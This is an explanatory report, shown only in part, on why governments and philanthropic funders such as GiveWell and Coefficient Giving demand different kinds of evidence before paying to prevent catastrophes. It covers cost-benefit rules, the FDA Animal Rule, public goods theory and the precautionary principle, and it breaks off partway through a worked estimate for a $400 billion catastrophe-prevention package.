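# Why governments and philanthropists ask for different evidence before paying to prevent catastrophes

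## What governments and philanthropists ask for before they pay

Governments and charitable funders both pay to prevent deaths, but they often ask for different kinds of evidence first. NASA, the US space agency, runs a planetary defence programme that looks for asteroids and comets on course for the Earth. In 2005 Congress told the agency to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across. In 2022 NASA flew a spacecraft into a small asteroid to test whether the collision would change its orbit, and it did. So astronomers know that the search finds asteroids and that a collision can move one. Congress pays for the programme without evidence that it has ever prevented a disaster. No experiment could supply that evidence, because there is only one Earth and impacts by objects at least 140 metres across come thousands of years apart.

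GiveWell, a US organisation that researches which charities do the most good for the money and advises donors, has for years recommended the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for insecticide-treated bednets. The case for the nets starts from experiments in which researchers gave nets to randomly chosen villages and compared child deaths there with those in villages that got none. Fewer children died in the villages with nets. Cheney (2019), in *GiveWell is exploring giving opportunities that are more difficult to measure*, used bednets as her example of the organisation's traditional focus. Donors have good reason to think that buying enough nets will save a life, even though they never learn whose.

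### The terms

The experiment with the nets was a *randomized trial*, in which researchers use chance to decide which people or places receive a programme, then compare outcomes with those that don't. Random assignment makes the comparison fair. Villages that volunteered for nets might have been richer or better run to begin with, and more of their children might have lived even without the nets.

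A trial is one way to establish *attributable impact*, a result that someone can trace to a particular gift or programme and that would not have happened without it. Asteroid defence can show very little attributable impact, because astronomers would have expected no large asteroid to hit the Earth in the next hundred years even if NASA had never looked for one.

People often confuse two thresholds that funders set. The *evidence bar* is how strong the evidence that a programme works must be before a funder will pay for it. The *funding bar* is how much good per dollar the funder must expect from it. A funder can set one high and the other low. A foundation that backs long shots with enormous payoffs has a low evidence bar but may have a very high funding bar. A health ministry that insists on trials and then buys treatments of modest benefit has a high evidence bar and a low funding bar.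 Criticising a funder for backing unproven programmes is therefore different from criticising it for accepting poor value.

The last term is the *value of a statistical life*, the amount of money an agency assigns to preventing one expected death. Agencies derive it from what people pay for small cuts in their own risk. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The figure is a price for small risks spread over many people, not an estimate of what any particular person is worth.

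### What US agencies must show

The main American text is Circular A-4, in which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, tells federal agencies how to analyse a regulation before they issue it. The version in force dates from September 2003. OMB replaced it in November 2023, but on 31 January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which directed OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the old one. OMB did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. By then the 2023 version had applied to proposed rules for less than a year.

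The circular's central method is *cost-benefit analysis*, which compares a policy's total expected benefits and costs in money. Analysts count lives using the value of a statistical life, and OMB noted in 2003 that most estimates of it fell between $1 million and $10 million. The circular does not require a randomized trial. An agency may base its estimates on epidemiology, engineering, market prices, surveys or expert judgement, as long as it explains where the numbers come from. For rules with effects of $1 billion a year or more, OMB asks for a formal analysis of the uncertainty, with probabilities. If the science is too limited to support probabilities, the agency may present separate scenarios without estimating how likely each one is.

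When benefits can't be quantified, the circular offers *break-even analysis*, which works out how effective a measure would have to be for its benefits to equal its cost. The Department of Homeland Security has relied on this method for counterterrorism rules because it has no reliable estimate of how likely an attack is. For example, a hypothetical security measure costs $100 million a year and guards against an attack that would do $10 billion of damage. The measure breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of that attack by one percentage point, because 1% of $10 billion is $100 million. The analyst then asks officials whether a reduction of that size is plausible.

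Break-even analysis is a useful discipline but a weak test. It shows how much a measure would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost, but an official must still judge whether it would. The test also gets easier to pass as the assumed damage grows. If the damage is put at $10 trillion, the same measure breaks even by cutting the risk by 0.001 percentage points a year. Almost anyone can find a reduction that small plausible, and no one could detect it in any record of past events.

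The circular also applies only to regulations, so it does not cover an asteroid survey, which is federal spending. OMB has a separate document for spending programmes, Circular A-94, which it revised in 2023 as well. Robinson noted in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that OMB kept the revised A-94 when it withdrew the revised A-4. She added that the costs of direct federal spending are less visible than those of regulation, because it is hard to trace a particular investment to anyone's taxes or to the national debt. Congress can fund a telescope without seeing any cost-benefit analysis.

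Even the rules on regulation are more lenient toward security. Executive Order 14192, which aims to cut the cost of federal rules, requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one. But its definition of "regulation" excludes anything issued for a military, national security or homeland security function.

US agencies can treat uncertainty as a reason to leave a benefit out of their calculations, which is the opposite of how a break-even analysis treats it. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that it would stop putting a money value on the illness and death that cleaner air avoids. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explained that the agency thought its old figures conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted. The EPA would still count the emissions themselves while it looked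 for other techniques. A month earlier, Shapiro's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) had warned that formal instructions to ignore benefit-cost analysis in certain circumstances might end the era in which every administration at least respected it as a norm. The written rules are a more reliable guide to what officials have agreed to ask for than to what happens in a given year.

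### The British manual

British departments follow *The Green Book* (2026), a manual from HM Treasury, the finance ministry, when they assess proposals for public spending. *The Green Book* acknowledges that the evidence behind a proposal is "often incomplete or inconclusive", and it does not require complete evidence before a proposal can go ahead. Officials must say where the uncertainty comes from and draw on evaluations of similar schemes. They must also raise their estimates of cost and time and lower their estimates of benefit, because earlier appraisals have regularly been too optimistic.

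The manual gives officials a lot of discretion over catastrophes. HM Treasury classes effects on national security as "generally unmonetisable", so a department need not value a safer country in pounds. It can instead compare the costs of different ways to reach the same level of safety. Officials should also consider tail risks, which are rare outcomes with extreme costs, such as a pandemic. HM Treasury cautions that the usual confidence intervals often fail to capture these risks. The manual sets no minimum ratio of benefits to costs. A proposal whose measured benefits fall short of its costs may still be good value if it has large benefits that nobody can price, but HM Treasury wants rigorous scrutiny of such cases.

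Break-even analysis is called *switching values* here. The official calculates how much an unpriced benefit would have to be worth for the proposal's benefits to outweigh its costs, then uses past evidence to judge whether the benefit is likely to be worth that much.

The manual's instruction on benefit-cost ratios does more than any of these to separate the British state from the philanthropists described below. Officials may use the ratios only to compare different ways of meeting the same objective. A civil servant can therefore use them to show that one vaccine stockpile is better value than another, but not that a stockpile is better value than a bypass. Ministers set the objectives before the analysis starts, so the appraisal does not cover whether the money would save more lives in a quite different programme.

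### The FDA's exception for drugs that nobody can test on people

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines in the US, states its exception for catastrophes more precisely than any of the documents above. For an ordinary drug, US law has since 1962 required evidence from "adequate and well-controlled" investigations, which in practice usually means randomized trials in patients. A treatment for inhaled anthrax, for example, cannot meet that standard, because doctors cannot ethically expose volunteers to a lethal agent and natural cases are too rare and scattered for a field trial.

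In 2002 the FDA adopted what people in the field call the Animal Rule. It lets the agency approve such a drug on evidence of efficacy from animals, on these conditions:

- scientists understand reasonably well how the agent harms the body and how the drug prevents the harm;
- the drug works in more than one animal species whose response should predict the human one, or in a single species that researchers have characterised well enough to rely on;
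- the animal studies measure something with a clear link to the benefit that doctors want in people, generally survival or the prevention of major illness;
- data on how the drug moves through the body and acts there allow the FDA to choose an effective human dose.

The manufacturer must still test the drug's safety in people. It must also study the drug in patients if an emergency ever makes that feasible and ethical. The FDA does not allow this route for a product that could qualify under the ordinary standard.

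The Animal Rule is the clearest case of a government deliberately relaxing its standard of evidence. Where human trials are impossible, the FDA instead requires an understood mechanism, results in a second animal species, an outcome relevant to humans and data for choosing a human dose. This is much stricter than break-even analysis, where a plausible story about a one-percentage-point cut in risk may be enough. Governments therefore have no single standard of evidence for catastrophes, and a drug against anthrax has to meet a higher one than a security rule against anthrax attacks.

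### GiveWell's standard and how it has moved

GiveWell's 2012 post *Our principles for assessing evidence* is the best statement of the trial-minded outlook in philanthropy. Because charities make strong claims about their effects, GiveWell assumes by default that the claims are too good to be true and looks for observations that would be hard to explain if that assumption were right. It holds that good evidence has four properties. The reported effects should matter: a charity that promises to raise incomes should show higher incomes, not just a count of training sessions. The charity's work should explain those effects better than anything else does. The cases studied should resemble what the next donation will pay for. The finding should also fit with everything else the evaluator knows.

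Trials are evidence for the second property, attribution. GiveWell called them a leading method for establishing it, "though not the only one", and said that the strongest cases combine several kinds of evidence. Its example was immunization, where careful studies show that well-run programmes save lives and national statistics show, less rigorously, that programmes in practice have reduced child deaths. So even in 2012 GiveWell did not strictly require a trial before funding a programme, although it is commonly thought to. It did give "essentially no weight" to stories about individual beneficiaries, the kind of evidence that charities most often offered.

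Jon Hansen criticised this outlook in a 2014 comment on the post. He thought that GiveWell favoured trials too much and therefore undervalued work less suited to them, especially famine relief. No experiment is needed to show what would happen without famine relief, since people without food go hungry. A GiveWell employee replied that the organisation advises on where the next dollar should go, not on how the world should divide its whole budget, and that disaster relief already had far more money than disaster preparation.

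Hansen's point about famine seems correct, and the reply does not really dispute it. The reply concerns how much good a programme must do to merit funding, rather than how much evidence is needed to show that it works. GiveWell was judging a grant against the best alternative use of the same money, which is a *marginal comparison*. A programme can fail this test even when everyone agrees that it works.

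In November 2025, GiveWell set its funding bar at eight times a benchmark for the good done by giving cash to people in extreme poverty (GiveWell, 2025). People still call this "eight times cash", which has become misleading. Until 2025, GiveWell based the benchmark on the main programme of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash with no conditions. New research then persuaded GiveWell that this programme does three to four times as much good as it had thought, but GiveWell kept the benchmark at its old value and stopped tying it to GiveDirectly. By GiveWell's estimates, a grant at the bar is therefore only two to three times as good as GiveDirectly's actual programme.

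The benchmark is about 0.003 units of value per dollar, where one unit is the good done by doubling consumption for a person who lives on $2.15 a day. That is roughly $330 per doubling, so a programme at eight times the benchmark has to do the same amount of good for about $40. GiveWell lowers the bar when it expects to have more money to give away and raises it when it expects to have less. It calls its estimates "extremely rough" and says that nobody should take them literally.

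By 2019 the organisation had begun to fund programmes whose effects trials cannot easily measure. Cheney reported on a $1.3 million grant to the Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention, which works to get the most lethal farm pesticides off the market. At least one in eight people who die by suicide do so by swallowing pesticide, and in Sri Lanka suicides fell after the government banned particularly dangerous products. This evidence is a before-and-after comparison, not a trial in which countries were randomly assigned to ban pesticides.

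Cheney reported Elie Hassenfeld, GiveWell's co-founder, as saying that staff used to ask whether a programme met their criteria, but would now make a best guess at how promising it was compared with the top charities. In this report's terms, GiveWell was merging part of its evidence bar into its funding bar, so weak evidence would lower its estimate of a programme's value but no longer rule the programme out at the start. Hassenfeld acknowledged the risk, saying he thought his staff were excellent at judging empirical research but had yet to show they could judge well without it.

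### Coefficient Giving and hits-based giving

Coefficient Giving, the large US grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has gone much further in that direction. Its stated minimum is a return of around 2,000x, though this is not a financial return.

Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* defines one "Coefficient Giving dollar", or $CG, as the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The organisation assumes that a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everybody, so giving $1 to someone who earns $500 a year creates about 100 $CG. In the studies it consulted on health, people would give up between six months' and ten years' income for an extra year of healthy life, or $25,000 to $500,000 at the reference income. The organisation chose a value within that range, 100,000 $CG. A bar of 2,000x means that each dollar should produce at least 2,000 $CG, which is the same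 as a year of healthy life for every $50.

GiveWell's bar of eight and Coefficient Giving's bar of 2,000 are multiples of different things. GiveWell compares a grant with giving money to someone in extreme poverty, while Coefficient Giving compares it with giving money to a middle-income American. This difference explains most of the gap between the two numbers.

How little direct evidence a grant may need is plain from the organisation's worked example. A team wants $350,000 to develop a cheap portable scanner that detects lead in paint. For the grant to do much good, official bodies must validate the scanner's accuracy, regulators in countries with a serious lead problem must adopt it, and their use of it must bring down the lead content of paint on sale. Staff guess a probability for each step and multiply. They arrive at an expected cut of 0.16% in the world's total harm from lead, worth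 about 2.3 billion $CG or 23,000 years of healthy life. Dividing by the cost gives roughly 6,500x, and the grant clears the bar three times over. The calculation does not include a trial of whether the scanner improves anyone's health, and it could not, because at that stage nobody has built the finished scanner. (Coefficient Giving has worked this method out most fully for health and economic grants. It says that similar principles guide its other work, which is a weaker claim than saying that every grant passes through the same spreadsheet.)

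A near-certain return of 3,000x would meet the bar, and so would a 10% chance of 30,000x. The second bet is an example of *hits-based giving*, which means making many grants that will probably fail because the funder expects a few large successes to outweigh the failures. Open Philanthropy set out the idea in a 2016 essay, where it said it was open to work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. For example, it considered a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths to be as good as a $1 million grant with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths.

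The essay also argues against requiring a minimum standard of evidence at all. Good evidence is expensive and takes sustained effort, so by the time it exists, other people have usually explored the idea and paid for it. A funder who insists on it will keep finding causes that no longer need the money. Some work, such as attempts to change policy, is also hard to test in any way that predicts success. Open Philanthropy's historical examples were the Rockefeller Foundation's research on crops, which led to the Green Revolution, Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill, and conservative donors' long investment in the American legal profession. It said there was no clear reason at the outset to expect any of them to succeed.

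These cases were chosen after they had succeeded, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged the problem of survivorship bias in a footnote. The cases show that requiring strong evidence first would have ruled out some of the most consequential gifts in history. But a funder can't learn from them how many gifts fail for each one that succeeds on this scale, and without that number can't judge whether the strategy as a whole is worthwhile.

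### Do the funders differ, or the dangers?

Open Philanthropy's essay argued that philanthropists are better placed than other institutions to back unproven ideas, because they have less need to justify their work to a wide audience. This is nearly the opposite of the simple view that governments gamble on prevention while philanthropists wait for proof, and comparing the essay with NASA's example casts doubt on that view.

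The rules themselves sort more neatly by type of danger than by type of funder.

| | Government | Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated, countable harms | The FDA wants controlled trials in people before it approves an ordinary medicine | GiveWell recommends bednets on the strength of randomized trials |
| Rare or global harms | The FDA accepts animal data; security agencies use break-even analysis; Congress funds asteroid surveys | Coefficient Giving funds work on pandemics and AI risk, on estimates and expert judgement |

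In the table, the two kinds of funder ask for rather similar evidence when they face the same danger, but each changes its demands as the danger changes. The FDA, for example, asks for human trials of an antibiotic for pneumonia but animal studies of a drug against a weaponised germ. Similarly, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz gave more than $75 million to GiveWell's top charities in 2017 through their foundation Good Ventures, as Cheney reported, and they have also been the main source of money for Open Philanthropy's long shots.

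Part of the difference in the evidence funders ask for comes from the problems they fund. Malaria kills children every year in thousands of villages, so researchers can divide the villages into groups and compare deaths. They can't do this for an asteroid strike or an engineered pandemic, so any funder who wants to act on those dangers has to accept another sort of evidence.

Governments and philanthropists still differ. The table compares the most demanding part of government with the most demanding part of philanthropy, and both are unusual. Outside medicine, British officials may fund ordinary, countable problems on incomplete evidence, where GiveWell in its early years would probably have declined. Only a small but influential group of philanthropists wants trials, and most donors have no real standard of evidence. Coefficient Giving observes that philanthropists tend to choose causes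 by personal experience, nearness and emotional appeal.

Two differences between the funders remain after those allowances. One is the standard of evidence they require. The FDA wrote a substitute standard for a danger that no trial can address, while GiveWell built its recommendations in a field where it seldom needed one. When GiveWell turned towards policy in 2019, it took up pesticides, tobacco and lead paint, which all cause countable harm every year. The nature of catastrophes explains why catastrophe prevention lacks trials, but not why a government goes ahead without them while a trial-based evaluator works on other problems.

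Governments and philanthropists also set the funding bar differently, even when the philanthropists don't require trials. Coefficient Giving uses one bar for many causes and moves money between them until the last dollar does about as much good in each. HM Treasury tells officials not to use their benefit-cost ratios in that way, and Congress has never bound itself to any such comparison. A government can therefore decide that a defence against asteroids is worth having and buy it without having to show that the same money would have saved fewer people elsewhere.

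There are five candidate explanations for what is left.

- *The duty to protect.* Citizens hold the state responsible for their safety as they hold no foundation responsible, so officials may feel bound to act against a danger before anyone can prove that the action works.
- *Public goods.* Protection from an asteroid is a public good, a benefit from which nobody can exclude anyone else and which one person's use does not diminish, and private givers tend to supply too little of such things unless the state pays through taxes.
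- *Political accountability.* Officials answer to voters and may fear the blame for a disaster they ignored more than the blame for money they spent on one that never came.
- *The comparison with proven aid.* A philanthropist who can buy a year of healthy life for about $50 gives up something fairly well known with every dollar that goes to a guess, and a ministry with a fixed task does not face that choice.
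- *The wish for attributable impact.* Donors may want a result that they can trace to their own gift, which bednets come close to offering and a catastrophe that never happened does not.

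## Public goods, the duty to protect, and the role of private foundations

### Who pays for a public good

Paul Samuelson, an American economist, worked out in 1954 how much of a public good, such as an asteroid survey, a society should buy. It should keep buying until the amounts that all the beneficiaries would pay for one more unit add up to the cost of that unit:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is what the first person would pay for one more unit, n is the number of people who benefit, and MC is what the unit costs. The rule for bread has no sum because a loaf feeds only one household. Each household buys bread until another loaf is worth less to it than the price. One telescope serves everybody at once, so its value is the total of what it is worth to each person.

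The US spent roughly $300 million on planetary defence in 2025 (Chevalier, 2025, *Existential AI risk*), or about $0.88 for each of 340 million Americans. Suppose the average American would pay $2 a year for the protection. The programme would then be worth $680 million to Americans as a whole, more than twice its cost. But nobody would spend $300 million alone to get $2 worth of safety. A self-interested person wouldn't volunteer 88 cents either, because it would fund only one part in 340 million of the programme, and she would get the rest of the protection anyway. If everyone *free-rides* like this, nobody pays for the programme. Funding it with a compulsory tax of 88 cents each would leave the average American $1.12 better off.

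Samuelson's condition also determines when to stop spending. Another $1 million for telescopes is worth spending if the average American would pay about 0.3 cents for the extra safety.

None of this reduces the evidence a programme needs. Samuelson's condition starts from what people would pay, and a sensible person would pay nothing for a survey that couldn't work. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, 88 cents is the right amount to pay for cutting someone's risk of death this year by about 1 in 11 million, but somebody still has to judge whether the programme does that. Samuelson's argument shows that the money should come from taxes, which would be just as true for a programme with excellent evidence.

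The argument also applies less directly to philanthropists. A donor who cares equally about all 340 million people counts the whole $680 million of benefit, which gives them a reason to pay that a self-interested person lacks. But this donor has less reason to give if they expect the government to pay anyway. If Congress would respond to a $10 million gift by cutting its own contribution by $10 million, the gift would add nothing to the search for asteroids. A philanthropist may therefore leave the survey to NASA even if fully convinced that it works.

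### Free-riding between states

The same problem arises between governments. If Congress counts only the benefits to Americans, it leaves out about 96% of the people whom a defence against a very large asteroid would protect. Chevalier points out that a government that paid for COVID-19 vaccines could give them to its own citizens first, whereas no government can reserve the benefits of preventing extinction for its own citizens. She finds that NASA and the European Space Agency account for the vast majority of the world's spending on asteroid defence, and that other countries spend almost nothing.

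The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister and economist Andrew Leigh, applies the same reasoning to laboratory safety, disease surveillance and safeguards on AI. Each government has reason to hope that others will pay. Leigh adds that most people who would benefit from humanity's survival have not been born, so they can't vote, buy insurance or sue anyone for neglecting them.

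The harm from free-riding depends on the danger. One capable state is enough to deflect an asteroid, and in the example above the $680 million benefit to Americans would justify the cost even if no other country contributed. Laboratory safety is harder, because a pathogen can escape from the country with the worst laboratories. Chevalier thinks AI may be harder still. If the US slowed its AI development to reduce the risk, other countries might see an economic opportunity and speed theirs up, which would undo some of the benefit.

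Public goods theory is a poor explanation for government generosity towards unproven prevention. It predicts that governments will spend too little on global dangers, though probably more than private citizens would.

### The duty to protect

A government also has a duty to protect its citizens, which a foundation does not. It taxes them whether or not they agree, and it forbids them to raise private armies or take land for flood walls. In return it claims to keep them safe. If a town floods because officials neglected the levee, the residents can fairly blame the government, even though it didn't cause the rain. On this view, a government is responsible for harms it fails to prevent as well as those it inflicts, so it must be able to defend a decision to wait for proof.

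The duty is real, I think most people would agree, but it is harder to apply than it looks.

Philosophers distinguish a positive duty to do good from a negative duty to refrain from doing harm. Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that people commonly consider negative duties weightier, and that a government is acting when it regulates. If a protective rule injures someone, the government has broken a negative duty in order to fulfil a positive one. The duty to protect therefore doesn't automatically outweigh the harm that protection does.

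Governments don't reliably fulfill their duty to protect. Critics say they spend too little before disasters and too much afterwards, according to *The Economics of Disaster Relief* (Dari-Mattiacci and Faure, 2015).

### The precautionary principle

Many environmental lawyers and campaigners derive from this duty a rule about evidence called the *precautionary principle*. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a mild version, under which "lack of full scientific certainty" is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, from a 1998 meeting of scientists, officials and activists, goes further by calling for precautions even when nobody has fully established cause and effect, and by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity.

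American officials have been more skeptical of the precautionary principle. John Graham ran the White House office that oversees regulation when it issued Circular A-4. He said in 2002 that the US government considered a universal precautionary principle mythical, "like a unicorn".

The best-known objection comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. If a government fears a terrorist attack with smallpox, the principle seems to require it to vaccinate everyone. But the traditional vaccine occasionally kills people who receive it, so the principle also seems to forbid vaccination. Sunstein thinks people miss the contradiction because they look at one danger at a time, usually a vivid or unfamiliar one.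 He does not object to paying to prevent a small chance of disaster, and gives counterterrorism as a case where the cost can be worth it.

Steel sets out the wider form of this criticism as a dilemma for the precautionary principle. The weak version is trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and the strong version contradicts itself.

The weak version of the precautionary principle may be less trivial than its critics suppose. The EPA, for example, cited uncertainty when it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cleaner air. An official who followed the Rio wording would at least have to explain why uncertainty about a benefit justifies leaving it out of the calculation.

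Sachs, a legal scholar who defends the strong version, denies that it ignores trade-offs or demands the removal of all risk. He argues that it makes the people who create a risk investigate and justify it before anyone gets hurt. That is a good answer for pesticides, and it could work for a company that builds dangerous technology. It doesn't help with asteroids, because nobody creates the risk and so nobody can be given the burden of proof.

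Another reply is to apply the principle only when the evidence of danger passes some threshold. Steel rejects this because evidence that the precaution itself does harm may pass the threshold too.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would restrict the principle to cases that meet four conditions:

- nobody knows anything about the probabilities;
- the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe;
- it costs very little;
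- every alternative might end in catastrophe.

Steel objects that almost any decision rule would recommend the precaution in such a case. The conditions also fit these dangers poorly, because astronomers can estimate the probability of an asteroid impact and no known measure is sure to prevent a catastrophe from AI.

The best reply to the charge of incoherence relies on *proportionality*, the idea that a precaution should match the size of the risk. Steel considers this idea the key to the reply but says it needs more development, since even a moderate precaution can do serious harm. One way to develop it is to apply the same standard of evidence to the precaution as to the threat, so that anyone who wants to act on weak evidence of a threat must also accept equally weak evidence that the remedy is dangerous. A telescope survey easily passes this test. A stockpile of smallpox vaccine also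 passes, because it injures almost nobody until doctors use it, but vaccinating the whole population before any attack might fail. Asteroid deflection needs closer scrutiny, because a state that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could in principle push one towards it.

Proportionality rescues the principle by making officials compare risks, which is much of what Sunstein wanted them to do in the first place.

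### When weaker evidence is enough

Steel also discusses an argument that does support a lower evidence bar. Philosophers of science call it the *argument from inductive risk*. How much evidence is enough to accept a claim depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong, and the two ways of being wrong can have very different costs. If a needless precaution wastes F and failing to take a needed one loses M, an official should act whenever the probability that the precaution is needed exceeds

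F / (F + M)

If a false alarm wastes $1 million and a missed danger costs $100 million, the threshold for acting is a 1 in 101 chance of danger, or about 1%. If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50%. Some philosophers object that acting as if a claim were true is different from accepting it as true. That distinction affects how scientists should report their findings, but a funder only has to decide whether to act.

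The formula doesn't depend on who the funder is, so a foundation that faced the same two costs would get the same 1%. The argument therefore justifies accepting weaker evidence for catastrophes than for ordinary harms, whether a government or a foundation is paying.

The duty to protect gives a government a separate reason to act on weaker evidence once it has taken on a task. A lifeguard must try to save a drowning swimmer with whatever method is available, even an untested one, while an untrained passer-by may reasonably go for help. Similarly, a government responsible for biodefence has to choose the best available measure, while a donor can decide to work on malaria instead. But the government also has a duty to protect people from road accidents and heart disease, so the duty alone can't determine how much it should spend on each. And an ineffective programme doesn't fulfil the duty,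 even if officials sincerely believe in it.

### Should a state or a donor mind the gamble?

A programme that may achieve nothing puts taxpayers' money at risk. In 1970, the American economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued that a government can usually ignore this risk. *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* (Gardner, 1979) quotes their claim that when the public bears the risk of an investment, "the total cost of risk bearing is insignificant".

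If a project is equally likely to gain or lose $300 million, most people who had to bear that risk alone would pay a great deal to avoid it. If 340 million Americans share it equally, each stands to gain or lose 88 cents. Someone who spends $50,000 a year, and who values every 1% rise in income equally, would pay about $0.000008 to avoid that risk. For the whole country that comes to roughly $2,600, which is negligible compared with the $300 million at stake.

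The total cost of bearing the risk is so small because the cost of a small gamble rises with the square of the stake. Doubling the number of taxpayers halves each person's stake and quarters each person's cost, so the total cost halves. Gallagher and Snow treat this fall in the total as the decisive step, since tiny costs to millions of people could otherwise add up to a large one. A government in this position should be *risk-neutral*, which means judging the project by the average of its possible results and ignoring how widely they vary.

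Catastrophe prevention breaks two of the theorem's conditions, both listed in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (Foldes and Rees, 1977). The first is that each person's share of the project must shrink towards zero as the population grows, but people don't divide a public good into shares. The second is that the project's returns must be unrelated to people's other income, but a defence against catastrophe brings its returns when everyone is losing at once.

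The second failure strengthens the case for prevention. If a disaster has a 1% chance of cutting everyone's income from $50,000 to $10,000, a measure that would leave them with $20,000 instead has an expected benefit of 1% of $10,000, or $100 a person. But an extra $10,000 is worth far more to people who have only $10,000 left, which is also why people buy fire insurance. Someone with the preferences described above would pay about $340 for the measure, more than three times its expected benefit.

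Projects that do best when the economy booms, such as many toll roads, need the opposite adjustment. Baumstark and Gollier argue in *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem* that governments have wrongly taken the theorem to mean they can ignore risk in public projects generally, and that this mistake helped expand the public sector in several western countries.

By Arrow and Lind's argument, a government can be risk-neutral and fund a measure that will probably fail, but it still needs a believable estimate of the chance that the measure works. The $340 assumes that it does work. If there is only a 10% chance of that, the same person should pay about $35, so a price of $100 is too high.

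An impartial donor should be close to risk-neutral, because the thousandth life they save matters as much as the first, whereas a person's second million dollars usually matters less to them than the first. Most gifts are also a small part of what donors and governments spend on a problem, so one failure changes the overall result very little. Hits-based giving relies on this reasoning, which is weaker when one foundation supplies much of a field's money, because its later grants may achieve less than its early ones and a single error of judgement can affect them all.

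Some philosophers think that anyone who chooses on behalf of strangers should be more cautious and give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Donors who are cautious about how the world turns out have an extra reason to pay for protection against catastrophe, and this caution is clearly about the people they want to help. They will prefer bednets if they are instead cautious about whether their own gift achieves anything, but that caution is not clearly about those people.

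### Reich's case for foundations

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, gives a reason to expect philanthropists to require less evidence than governments. In his 2018 book *Just Giving*, he observes that foundations answer to neither voters nor customers, so a foundation with an endowment can fail for decades and carry on. Reich considers this odd in a democracy, but he also thinks it makes foundations well suited to what he calls *discovery*, which means paying for long, uncertain experiments in social policy that governments and companies avoid. If an experiment succeeds, citizens and officials can decide whether to adopt it.

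Reich had defended the idea earlier in Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, a reply to his critics. He acknowledged that government research agencies also fund discovery, but argued that politicians can interfere with them, citing a Senate vote to end nearly all federal funding for political science research. He also worried about foundations caring too much about their reputations, since a foundation that wants public approval will be less willing to risk failure.

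If Reich is right, foundations should try projects on weak evidence, and governments should wait for the results before they spend tax money on a national programme. GiveWell's early insistence on strong evidence would then suit a finance ministry better than a private donor.

Reich's argument only partly fits catastrophe prevention, because it depends on somebody learning whether the experiment worked. A foundation can pay for a new sensor and find out in a few years whether it detects dangerous viruses, but it probably can't find out whether the sensor has prevented a pandemic. When the foundation hands the idea over, officials still have to decide whether to buy a national network without that evidence. Reich's argument is also about what foundations can do. When asked whether they actually deliver discovery, he said he didn't know.

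### Private power without accountability

Reich's critics worry more about power than about results. Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist, thinks democracies should be deeply suspicious of the idea that rich people are better at discovery than other citizens. *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, in Boston Review, argues that the benefits of discovery may only somewhat reduce the harm that plutocratic institutions do to a democracy. Saunders-Hastings proposed public grants for experiments, with a jury or lottery choosing the winners. Reich answered that government research agencies already award grants in much the same way.

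The philosopher Seana Shiffrin was concerned that foundations sometimes claim seats on the boards of the organisations they fund, or take part in their decisions. A charity that depends on one donor may find it hard to refuse. Reich agreed with her modest proposals to discourage this. Two other critics wanted to cap a foundation's assets, at $5 billion or $15 billion. Reich saw no pressing need for a cap, and pointed out that the Gates Foundation gave away about $3 billion a year when American public spending on schools exceeded $600 billion.

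That comparison is less reassuring in a small field, where one foundation may pay for much of the research and employ many of the people who would otherwise criticise it. Weak evidence makes the problem worse because outsiders have much less to check when a grant rests on the private judgement of a foundation's staff. With bednets, anyone can read the trials and challenge a donor who misuses them. Voters can at least remove a government whose spending rests on similar judgements.

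## How the alternative use of money sets the proof required

A funder that spends $1 billion on preventing catastrophes gives up whatever else the money would have bought. A rough guess that prevention would do better may be enough if the alternative is mediocre, but if the alternative reliably saves lives cheaply, the estimate for prevention has to be higher, more precise, or both. Economists have built models of catastrophe spending that can be used to calculate how much higher.

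### A $400 billion package

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply US agencies' ordinary methods to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. The package includes prototype vaccines, a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens, stronger nuclear inspections and research on AI safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

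The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. On these figures, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in one this decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

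The package would cost $319.6 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. Nearly all of the money is for biological threats, and AI gets at most $10 billion. They calculate the benefit in five steps:

1. The package cuts the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points (pp).
2. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 of the world's 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055pp.
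3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
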